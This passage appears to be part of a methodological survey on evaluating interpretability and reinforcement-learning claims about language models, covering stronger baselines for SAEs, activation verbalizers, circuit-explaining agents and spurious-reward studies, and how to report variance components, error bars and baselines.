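Several well-known effects shrank or disappeared when researchers compared them with a stronger baseline. An early example is saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced a network's classification of an image. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, so a map that outlined the bird in a photograph looked like a good explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps even though the randomized network could no longer recognize anything. These maps mostly traced edges in the photograph. Maps based on plain gradients did change, so they passed this test.

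### SAEs trained on random language models

Researchers often take a high autointerpretability score as evidence that an SAE has found something the language model learned, implicitly using chance as the baseline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter baseline, SAEs trained on models with random weights. The study trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. It then computed fuzzing scores, which test feature descriptions on highlighted words, for 100 features from each SAE.

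On the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Another control, which ran the trained model on noise by giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred, scored close to chance. If the noise control had been the only baseline, the trained model's high scores would have looked like a result of training.

A model with random weights still preserves information about the text, as in the probing example in the previous section. A word that is a single token always enters the model as the same vector, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "Monday", and the description "the word Monday" will score well. To detect these features, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is low when a feature responds to only a few different tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models. In random models,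 it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. The trained models therefore probably had more abstract features, but the autointerpretability scores didn't reflect this.

In some cases, trained models do beat random ones. On the smallest Pythia models, random weights gave relatively low scores. Heap and colleagues also cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that autointerpretability scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the gap appears in chess because rare inputs in language, such as unusual words, tend to match distinct concepts, while a useful chess concept needn't be rare.

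An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title criticizes the metrics instead of SAEs, which fits the evidence better.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values and trained everything else as usual. In a milder version, they let the decoder directions change during training but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

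One study tested whether descriptions of 200 features from each sparse autoencoder (SAE) could be used to tell text that activated a feature from text that didn't. The descriptions gave the right answer 90% of the time for an SAE trained normally on Gemma-2-2B and 88% of the time for an SAE with a near-random decoder. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the normally trained SAE scored 40 points above chance but only 2 points above the SAE with a near-random decoder.

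The table gives three other metrics for the same kind of SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature classifies texts, for example by topic, where chance is again 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

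| Metric | Fully trained | Near-random decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is true only if we pick the best baseline for each metric. The near-random decoder does well on editing but worse on probing, and the random decoder does the reverse. Across several layers, models and SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines are as good as the trained SAEs, because each used only three training seeds. For example, the trained SAE leads the random decoder on probing by 0.03, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.08.

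The description test also depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In the SAE with a near-random decoder, the encoder was free to learn, so its features could respond to meaningful patterns in the text. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The test is therefore sensitive to whether the encoder has learned anything, but it can't show whether a feature's decoder direction is meaningful.

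The near-random decoder could also learn more than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in this model's activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a near-random direction is extremely unlikely to match a given true feature closely, but a partial match might be enough for editing. When they raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. A decoder frozen at the same kind of random start scored 0.56. Part of the strongest baseline's success may therefore come from learned directions, which it was supposed to lack.

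On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.51 on the editing test and the random versions scored 0.49 to 0.51. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The similar scores show that none of the SAEs could edit facts well, so they aren't evidence that random directions work as well as learned ones.

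The clearest result comes from artificial data, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. You therefore can't tell from explained variance which design recovers more features.

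Both studies show that a high score on these metrics doesn't establish that an SAE has found features the model learned or uses. Trained SAEs may still have found such features, since two SAEs with the same score can differ in ways the metric doesn't measure. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Evidence for SAEs would have to come from tests that random versions fail, such as the chess comparison.

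### SAE probes against simpler probes

Researchers hoped that probes trained on SAE features would outperform those trained on raw activations, particularly when labeled data are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using datasets with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. They compared choosing from ordinary probing methods alone with choosing from those methods plus SAE probes. In both cases, they chose a method for each dataset using validation data and measured its performance on test data.

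SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods didn't consistently improve performance. Testing the effect of adding them is fairer than counting how often an SAE probe does best, because a method that is occasionally best is useful only if a researcher can tell in advance when to choose it.

SAEs had also seemed promising for finding mislabeled data, detecting spurious correlations and combining information from several tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues achieved similar results on all three with simple methods that didn't use an SAE. Every task in the study came with labels, so the study didn't test whether SAEs are useful for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to label.

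### Descriptions of activations

Some methods turn a language model's activations into text by giving them to a second model, called a verbalizer. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into an ordinary model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all the tokens into a model trained to answer questions about them. Earlier studies tested both methods on simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text, and took correct answers as evidence that the verbalizer could read the first model's knowledge.

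*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) added a baseline that received the original text and the question but no activations. The table gives average accuracy on six types of fact or attribute.

| Test | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Real facts, Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
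| Invented people, stereotypical attributes | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Invented people, shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Invented people, made-up attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On real facts, neither method beat the text-only baseline on average, although LIT did significantly better on a few types of fact. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations. Answering questions from the reconstructed text was 64% accurate, compared with 61% for LIT on the same layer. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

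This baseline can't show whether the verbalizer's correct answers come from the knowledge of the model being described or from the verbalizer's own, because the two started as copies of the same model and knew the same facts. Li and colleagues therefore trained the model being described on biographies of invented people, whose attributes the verbalizer had never seen.

When the attributes fit stereotypes about the names, LIT scored 0.33, more than twice the text-only baseline. Part of this lead may come from the scoring rule, which counted only the first 20 tokens of an answer. LIT had learned to answer briefly, while the text-only model often gave longer answers. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 0.04, which suggests it had been inferring the attributes from the names. Patchscopes still scored 0.12, probably because it makes one attempt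 per layer and counts as correct if any attempt contains the answer, so it can match a common sport or game by luck.

The zeros for made-up attributes are weaker evidence, because the verbalizer would have had to produce names it had never encountered. In a further test, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the made-up facts too. LIT's average accuracy was then 0.24 when the first model had been trained on the facts and 0.27 when it hadn't, while Patchscopes' was 0.35 and 0.37. The verbalizers seem to have relied on their own training in both cases.

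It's less clear whether they missed information that was present in the activations. A linear probe trained on the activations of the model that had learned the facts was right only 25% of the time, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The activations may not have contained the facts in a form that any method could easily read.

Later verbalizers address part of this criticism. The training tasks in *Activation Oracles* (2025) include predicting tokens before or after the ones whose activations the oracle receives, so the oracle can't succeed just by reconstructing its input. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), activation oracles can also recover secrets that researchers trained into a model. This is stronger evidence than answering questions about real facts, since the prompt doesn't contain the secret. But the same paper found that the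 explanations in its own tests drew on the verbalizer's processing instead of the monitored model's.

A method can guess secret information correctly, so its success rate needs a baseline. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives each model a different target word and reports how often the descriptions of each model mentioned every target word. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other target words. A high success rate for "book" is therefore weak evidence that the method works. False positives were rare for most other words, so correct answers for those words are more convincing.

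### Circuit explanations a model may remember

Language models can now run interpretability experiments, and a natural way to test them is to compare their conclusions with published research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this for six published circuit analyses. The researchers built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designed experiments on each component of a circuit and described its role. GPT-5 then judged which of the experts' descriptions the agent's description matched best. The agent appeared competitive with human experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once.

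The comparison lacked a baseline run without experimental results. When the researchers asked Claude directly about the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, it listed the components and their roles from memory. GPT-5 also recalled the circuit. Ordinary runs showed little sign of this recall, because Claude didn't mention recognizing the task, rarely used the original paper's terms and still made mistakes. For another circuit, which it didn't openly recall, Claude guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

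To estimate the role of memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of randomly shuffled values into the experimental results for indirect object identification. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. They conclude that memory alone can't explain the agent's performance.

This is a reasonable conclusion, but the test doesn't measure how much memory helped. An agent might rely on its memory until the results clearly contradict it, which would produce the same pattern. Shuffled results can also mislead an agent into doing worse than it would with no results. A more direct baseline would give Claude only the task and the component's position, then score its guesses with the same judge. Guesses are more likely to be right for some circuits than others. One of the six circuits has only two groups of components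 with different roles, so a random match would be right about half the time.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The score is higher when heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. Across five circuits, the experts' groups averaged 0.13, the agent's −0.01 and random groups −0.24. The agent's groups therefore reflect some real structure, but an agent that remembered the experts' groups would score well too. To rule out memory, researchers would have to use the measure on unpublished circuits.

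### Reinforcement learning and understated starting scores

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems with known answers and rewards it when its final answer is correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 49.4% to 78.5%. Random rewards raised it to 70.8%. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem.

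These gains depend on how well the models did before training. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven popular papers, including these two, with official figures and standardized evaluations. They concluded that most of the papers had substantially understated the starting scores, which left the size of the improvement unclear. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did in a proper evaluation. Better prompts, sampling temperatures, output limits and answer extraction could produce much of the same improvement without any training.

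Chandak and colleagues used a starting score of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taken from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Shao and colleagues had also tested the untrained model with several prompts. The table shows how much of Shao and colleagues' gains remains when we subtract each of these starting scores from the trained models' scores with the default prompt.

| Evaluation of the untrained model | Starting accuracy | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards |
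|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 49.4% | 21.4 points | 29.1 points |
| "Math Problem:" before each question | 55.8% | 15.0 points | 22.7 points |
| Prompt from *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 9.2 points | 16.9 points |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 7.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Published score from *A Sober Look* | 64.3% | 6.5 points | 14.2 points |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 2.0 points | 9.7 points |

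The best starting score came from a prompt containing the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum". The gain from random rewards over this score is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 points. The starting score is probably a little too high, because the prompt was the best of five on the test questions themselves.

Unreadable answers could explain some of the low starting score. With the default prompt, the scoring program could read only 78.9% of the model's answers. If the rest were marked wrong but would have been right as often as the readable ones, the true starting accuracy would be about 63% (49.4/78.9) instead of 49.4%. Readability can't explain all the differences between prompts, though, because the prompt from *A Sober Look* produced more readable answers than the placeholder text (93.1% against 84.1%) but lower accuracy.

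The critique is itself weakened by comparing scores from different evaluation setups. A better setup might raise a trained model's score as well as an untrained one's, and the true gain would then be larger than the table suggests. The proper test is to run both models under the same range of settings. Chandak and colleagues called on researchers to release their trained models and individual answers so that others could do this.

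### How the researchers replied

The Spurious Rewards team replied in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which reported that the findings held across several prompts and provided links to the trained models. The post presented the success of the placeholder prompt as a separate finding. This reply supports the claim that training with random rewards can change the model's behavior, but it confirms that much of the improvement is possible without training. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

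Wang and colleagues acknowledge that learning the right answer format may account for most of the gain from training on some single problems, and for a large part of the gain from ordinary training sets. They say that some problems, including their main example, produce a further improvement. As a baseline, they trained the smaller model only to produce more varied outputs, with no reward for correct answers, and its accuracy rose by 27.4 points. The best result from a single problem was a gain of 37.6 points, about 10 more than the baseline.

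Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to a feature of the training algorithm, GRPO, that strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, this includes writing code as part of its reasoning. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem. When two options were equally good, GRPO favored the one that was more likely at the start.

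Memorization is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The same review describes a third view, that the algorithm's bias is too small to matter and stronger models benefit more. According to the review, the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that in some experiments random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes made reasoning worse.

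### A gain that survived

The gain from correct rewards is smaller than it first appeared, but it remains in several stronger comparisons. It is 9.7 points, or about 3.5 standard errors, when measured from the best starting score in the table.

Training with random rewards is an even better baseline. It uses the same problems, algorithm and default prompt, and gives the model the same chance to learn the answer format, but the reward contains no information about which answers are right. The model trained with correct rewards scored 7.7 points higher on MATH-500 than the one trained with random rewards. This difference is a better estimate of what the model gained from the information in the reward than the original 29.1 points. The standard error from the questions alone is about 2.7 points, and variation between training runs would add to it.

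Results from other tests and models support the same conclusion. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the alternatives changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues found substantial gains for the OLMo models only with correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study in which only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems the model could not have memorized.

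These results make it unlikely that prompts, formatting or memorization explain the whole gain. They don't show that training taught the models new ways to reason, because correct rewards could also make a model more reliable at using abilities it already had.

### Four kinds of fault

When poor settings lowered a baseline's score, readers can often tell by checking other published scores for the same model and test. The other faults in these cases are harder to detect from a paper, because somebody usually has to run the missing baseline.

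| Fault | Case | Original result | Result with a stronger comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline lacked structure present without learning | Saliency maps from guided backpropagation | Maps outlined the object | Nearly the same maps from random weights |
| | Descriptions of SAE features in Pythia-6.9B | Well above chance | Similar to random weights |
| | Descriptions of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B | 40 points above chance | 2 points above a near-random decoder |
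| No simple competing method | SAE probes | Better on some datasets | No consistent gain over ordinary probes |
| Answer available from another source | LIT on real facts, Llama | 64% accuracy | No lead over text alone |
| | LIT on invented people | 33% accuracy | 4% after shuffling the attributes |
| | Agents that explain circuits | Competitive with experts | Unknown without experimental results |
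| Baseline tested under poor settings | Random rewards | 21.4-point gain | 2.0 points above the best prompt |
| | Correct rewards | 29.1-point gain | 9.7 points above the best prompt |
| | Training on one problem | 37.6-point gain | About 10 points above training without a reward |

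## Reporting the result

Readers can't tell whether a corpus went untested or a baseline is missing unless a paper states what the researchers varied and what they kept the same. Many benchmark papers omit statistics entirely; *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 reported any.

### What to include, in order

1. **The claim and its universe of generalization.** State what the score should distinguish, and which prompts, seeds, corpora or models the claim covers.
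2. **The design.** Give the number of levels of each facet, which facets are crossed or nested, which are random, and how many scores are missing.
3. **The variance components.** Give an interval for each one and name the estimation method. Include components near zero.
4. **The coefficient that suits the claim.** Use the generalizability coefficient for rankings and the dependability coefficient for cutoffs. Say how many scores each average contains.
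5. **The standard error of the headline number.** It should include every random facet.
6. **The baseline.** Give its score and an interval on the difference.
7. **Everything held fixed.** List each choice that had only one level.

The error bar depends on the claim, so the report states the claim first. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 1,000 questions, and it answers each question ten times. The standard error is 0.4 percentage points for benchmark accuracy but 1.0 for generalized accuracy. A difference between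 two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

The comparison with the baseline needs an interval on the difference, because comparing two separate intervals can mislead. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, treats non-overlapping intervals as evidence of a difference and fully overlapping ones as evidence of equivalence. But two independent scores with equal standard errors have to differ by 3.9 standard errors before their 95% intervals separate, while a difference of 2.8 is already significant. Full overlap may only mean that the study was too small to detect a difference.

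### A completed example

In this invented study, a researcher scores descriptions of an SAE's features, and chance is 0.5.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On English text in general, the descriptions predict when this SAE's features are active, and do so better than descriptions from an SAE trained on random weights. The scores also rank the features. The claim covers features active in all ten corpora. |
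| Design | 100 features × 10 corpora, with two draws of examples nested in each combination (2,000 scores, none missing). Features, corpora and draws are random. The researcher sampled 150 features and excluded 50 that were inactive in at least one corpus. |
| Variance components (REML, 95% intervals) | Features: 0.012 (0.009 to 0.017)<br>Corpora: 0.0025 (0.001 to 0.010)<br>Feature × corpus: 0.015 (0.013 to 0.018)<br>Draws: 0.020 (0.018 to 0.022) |
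| Coefficient | Generalizability coefficient for a feature's average over 20 scores: 0.83 (0.77 to 0.87) |
| Headline number | Average score 0.74, standard error 0.020, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Baseline | SAE trained on the same model with random weights, scored on the same corpora: 0.65. Difference: 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) |
| Held fixed | One language model and layer, one trained SAE of each kind, one explainer, one scoring model, one prompt for each |

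A reader can check the standard error from the components:

√(0.012/100 + 0.0025/10 + 0.015/1,000 + 0.020/2,000) = 0.020.

Corpora contribute 63% of this error variance, so anyone who wants a more precise average should add corpora, not draws.

The interval extends 2.1 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96, because ten corpora give only a rough estimate of the variance between them. The correction matters more when a facet has fewer levels, such as three prompts. In such cases, Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 80–90% of the time. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the fitted model, fixed this.

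### What "mean ± standard deviation over seeds" leaves out

Suppose the researcher had used only encyclopedia text, with five draws for each feature. Many papers would report the result in one line:

> Autointerpretability score: 0.76 ± 0.01 (mean ± standard deviation over five seeds)

The seeds here select new examples, but the line doesn't say so. A reader might reasonably think that the researcher had trained five SAEs.

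With the components above, the standard deviation between draws is √(0.020/100) = 0.014. For a claim about text in general, the standard error of the 0.76 is 0.053, almost four times as large. Running more seeds wouldn't reveal this, because every seed uses the same corpus.

The line also doesn't show whether the scores can rank the features. The standard deviation over seeds would be the same whether the 100 descriptions were equally good or differed widely, because lasting differences between features affect every seed's average equally. A reader also can't tell whether an SAE trained on random weights would score 0.76.

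Even the ± 0.01 is imprecise. A standard deviation estimated from five values has a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

### Existing checklists

After their experiments on feature descriptions, Van der Ben and colleagues proposed a Minimum Reporting Checklist. It covers the corpus, the number of activating examples and how the researcher selected them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It leaves out the scoring model, which they held fixed in their experiments, and the SAE's training seed. It also doesn't require a baseline or an error bar on the average score.

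In Van der Ben and colleagues' second proposal, the Stability Check, researchers repeat the scoring while varying one factor, by default the draw of examples. The metric passes if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. The check can catch a bad metric with little work, but a metric that passes across draws may still be unreliable across corpora. The check also uses the ICC for single scores, while a paper may report averages. A metric with an ICC of 0.40 for one draw would fail, even though an average over five draws would have a reliability of 0.77.

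*How many prompts, models, and runs?* has the most complete list of what to report for AI judges. The list includes all variance components with intervals, both coefficients, which facets are fixed and why, how researchers established that prompts were equivalent, how many outputs they couldn't use, and which biases they tested for. One such bias is a preference for longer answers, which the reliability figures missed in the tutorial's own example. The list doesn't include the standard error of an average score.

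*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is a checklist for behavioral and social scientists who use language models. Its 14 core items include the exact model version, the settings, the seed, the number of runs and the full prompts. Researchers must also disclose whether they changed prompts after seeing interim outputs, which helps readers judge the risk of selective reporting. But a study could complete the whole checklist with one prompt and one run, and no core item requires a standard error or confidence interval for the results. The items on training-data leakage and comparisons with other methods are optional.

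Government guidance puts more emphasis on error bars. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK and the US, recommends standard errors or intervals, several trials per question and complete logs in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document doesn't specify which sources of error an interval should include, and it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

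The network also recommends tuning prompts on different questions from those used for the final score, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final test as a starting point. Using separate questions prevents the inflation that comes from choosing the best prompt on the test questions, but scoring on only a quarter of the questions doubles the standard error from question sampling. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that large tests need a smaller share for tuning.

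NIST released a related draft for comment in January 2026 and describes it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has a section on analyzing and reporting results, and *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and suitably qualified claims. Researchers at Princeton University responded that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective in its own right because accuracy alone is insufficient.

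NIST's separate statistical report divides variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. But if every question uses the same template, neither component measures the template's effect.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires reports to include a measure of uncertainty and to state the confidence level of any confidence interval. Its sample wording gives a mean of 47.3%, a standard deviation of 8.2% and a best run of 68.8%, which used a slightly different prompt. Disclosing the different prompt is useful, but readers can't tell how much of the 8.2% came from differences between prompts.

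The table compares the four most detailed lists with the parts of an adequate report.

| Source | Scope of claim | Variance components | Reliability | Error of the average | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| *How many prompts, models, and runs?* | Through fixed facets | Yes | Yes | No | Human ratings |
| *GUIDE-LLM* | No | No | For human reviewers | No | Optional |
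| International Network | Yes | No | Optional, for judges | Yes | Depends on purpose |

No single list covers everything, so a researcher would do best to combine the tutorial's list with the network's advice on error bars and add a baseline that accounts for leakage.

### The problem with fixed cutoffs

No single cutoff for an ICC works, because an ICC, like any reliability coefficient, depends on how much the objects being measured differ. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor and one of at least 0.75 as good, although they say lower values can be acceptable in some applications.

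A scoring method with the same error can have a good ICC on one set of features and a poor ICC on another, because the ICC also depends on how much the true scores vary. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.10, or a variance of 0.01. In a mixed set of features whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80. In a more uniform set with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.20.

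Cutoffs are also easy to game. If a researcher replaces 20 of 100 similar features with features that score 0.30 lower because their descriptions are nonsense, the variance between features rises from 0.0025 to 0.0169. The ICC rises from 0.20 to 0.63 and passes the cutoff, but the method ranks the other 80 features no better than before.

Sampling error makes the boundary even less meaningful. For detection scores on Pythia, the ICC between two explainers was 0.747, just short of "good", with an interval from 0.591 to 0.854. Safety thresholds have the same problem. If developers become concerned when a model answers 25% of a test correctly, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. Luettgau and colleagues, who describe this problem, recommend basing such decisions on probabilities.

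For features, a researcher can report the probability of a wrong choice. With an error standard deviation of 0.10, a feature whose true score is 0.10 lower than another's will get the higher measured score 24% of the time, in both the mixed set and the uniform set. The ICC is still useful for showing whether a method can rank a particular set of features.

Researchers can decide before the study how much error their purpose can tolerate, which stops them from excusing a bad result after seeing it. The best argument for fixed cutoffs is that they give this same protection, but researchers don't need fixed cutoffs to get it.

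### Is a full design too expensive?

Cost is a serious objection. Luettgau and colleagues note that running a single task on some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars, and the International Network does not settle what evaluators with limited resources should prioritize.

Messing's safety study supports part of the objection. A design with three prompts and three judges cost 9 times as much as the simplest design. The full design, with five prompts and eight runs, cost 120 times as much as the simplest and reduced the error by only another 3%. Crossing every facet at many levels usually isn't worth the money.

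Messing suggests that researchers can identify the largest source of error without a full design, using 30 items, two prompts and three runs (about 180 calls, for less than $1). That price applies to short answers from existing models. When every new level requires training another SAE or spending 11 GPU-hours on another lens, researchers may have to hold that facet fixed and limit their claims to the levels they tested.

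Small teams that rely on AI judges also have to deal with the judges' bias, which more judgments can't remove. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* calls significance tests on raw judge scores the most dangerous common statistical choice. It provides tests that correct for the bias and explains how to combine human and AI scores.

### The smallest honest report

A team with one corpus and a few seeds can still report a useful result. For the encyclopedia study above, it might write:

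> On encyclopedia text, descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features of this SAE scored 0.76 on average (95% interval 0.73 to 0.79, allowing for the choice of features and examples). Each feature's score is an average over five draws, with a reliability of 0.87 on this corpus. An SAE trained on random weights scored 0.66 on the same corpus, a difference of 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15). The study used one corpus, one trained SAE of each kind, one explainer and one scoring model, and did not measure how the results would change with others.

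The reliability of 0.87 is higher than the 0.83 in the ten-corpus study because, with a single corpus, the feature × corpus interaction counts as a real difference between features. For a claim about text in general, the reliability would be only 0.39. The team can't estimate that lower figure from its own data, so it should name the corpus wherever it describes the features as interpretable, including in the abstract.

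If changing the seed means retraining the SAE rather than selecting new examples, the team should say so and list each SAE's average. With only three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it, so the three averages are more informative than a "±".

If the team can make only one addition, it should score the same features once on a very different second corpus. This adds 100 scores to the original 500, plus the work of preparing the corpus. With the components in the example, the two sets of feature scores would correlate at about 0.31, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.48. This would show that the best-described features on encyclopedia text may not be the best-described elsewhere, though one additional corpus wouldn't be enough to estimate the variance between corpora.
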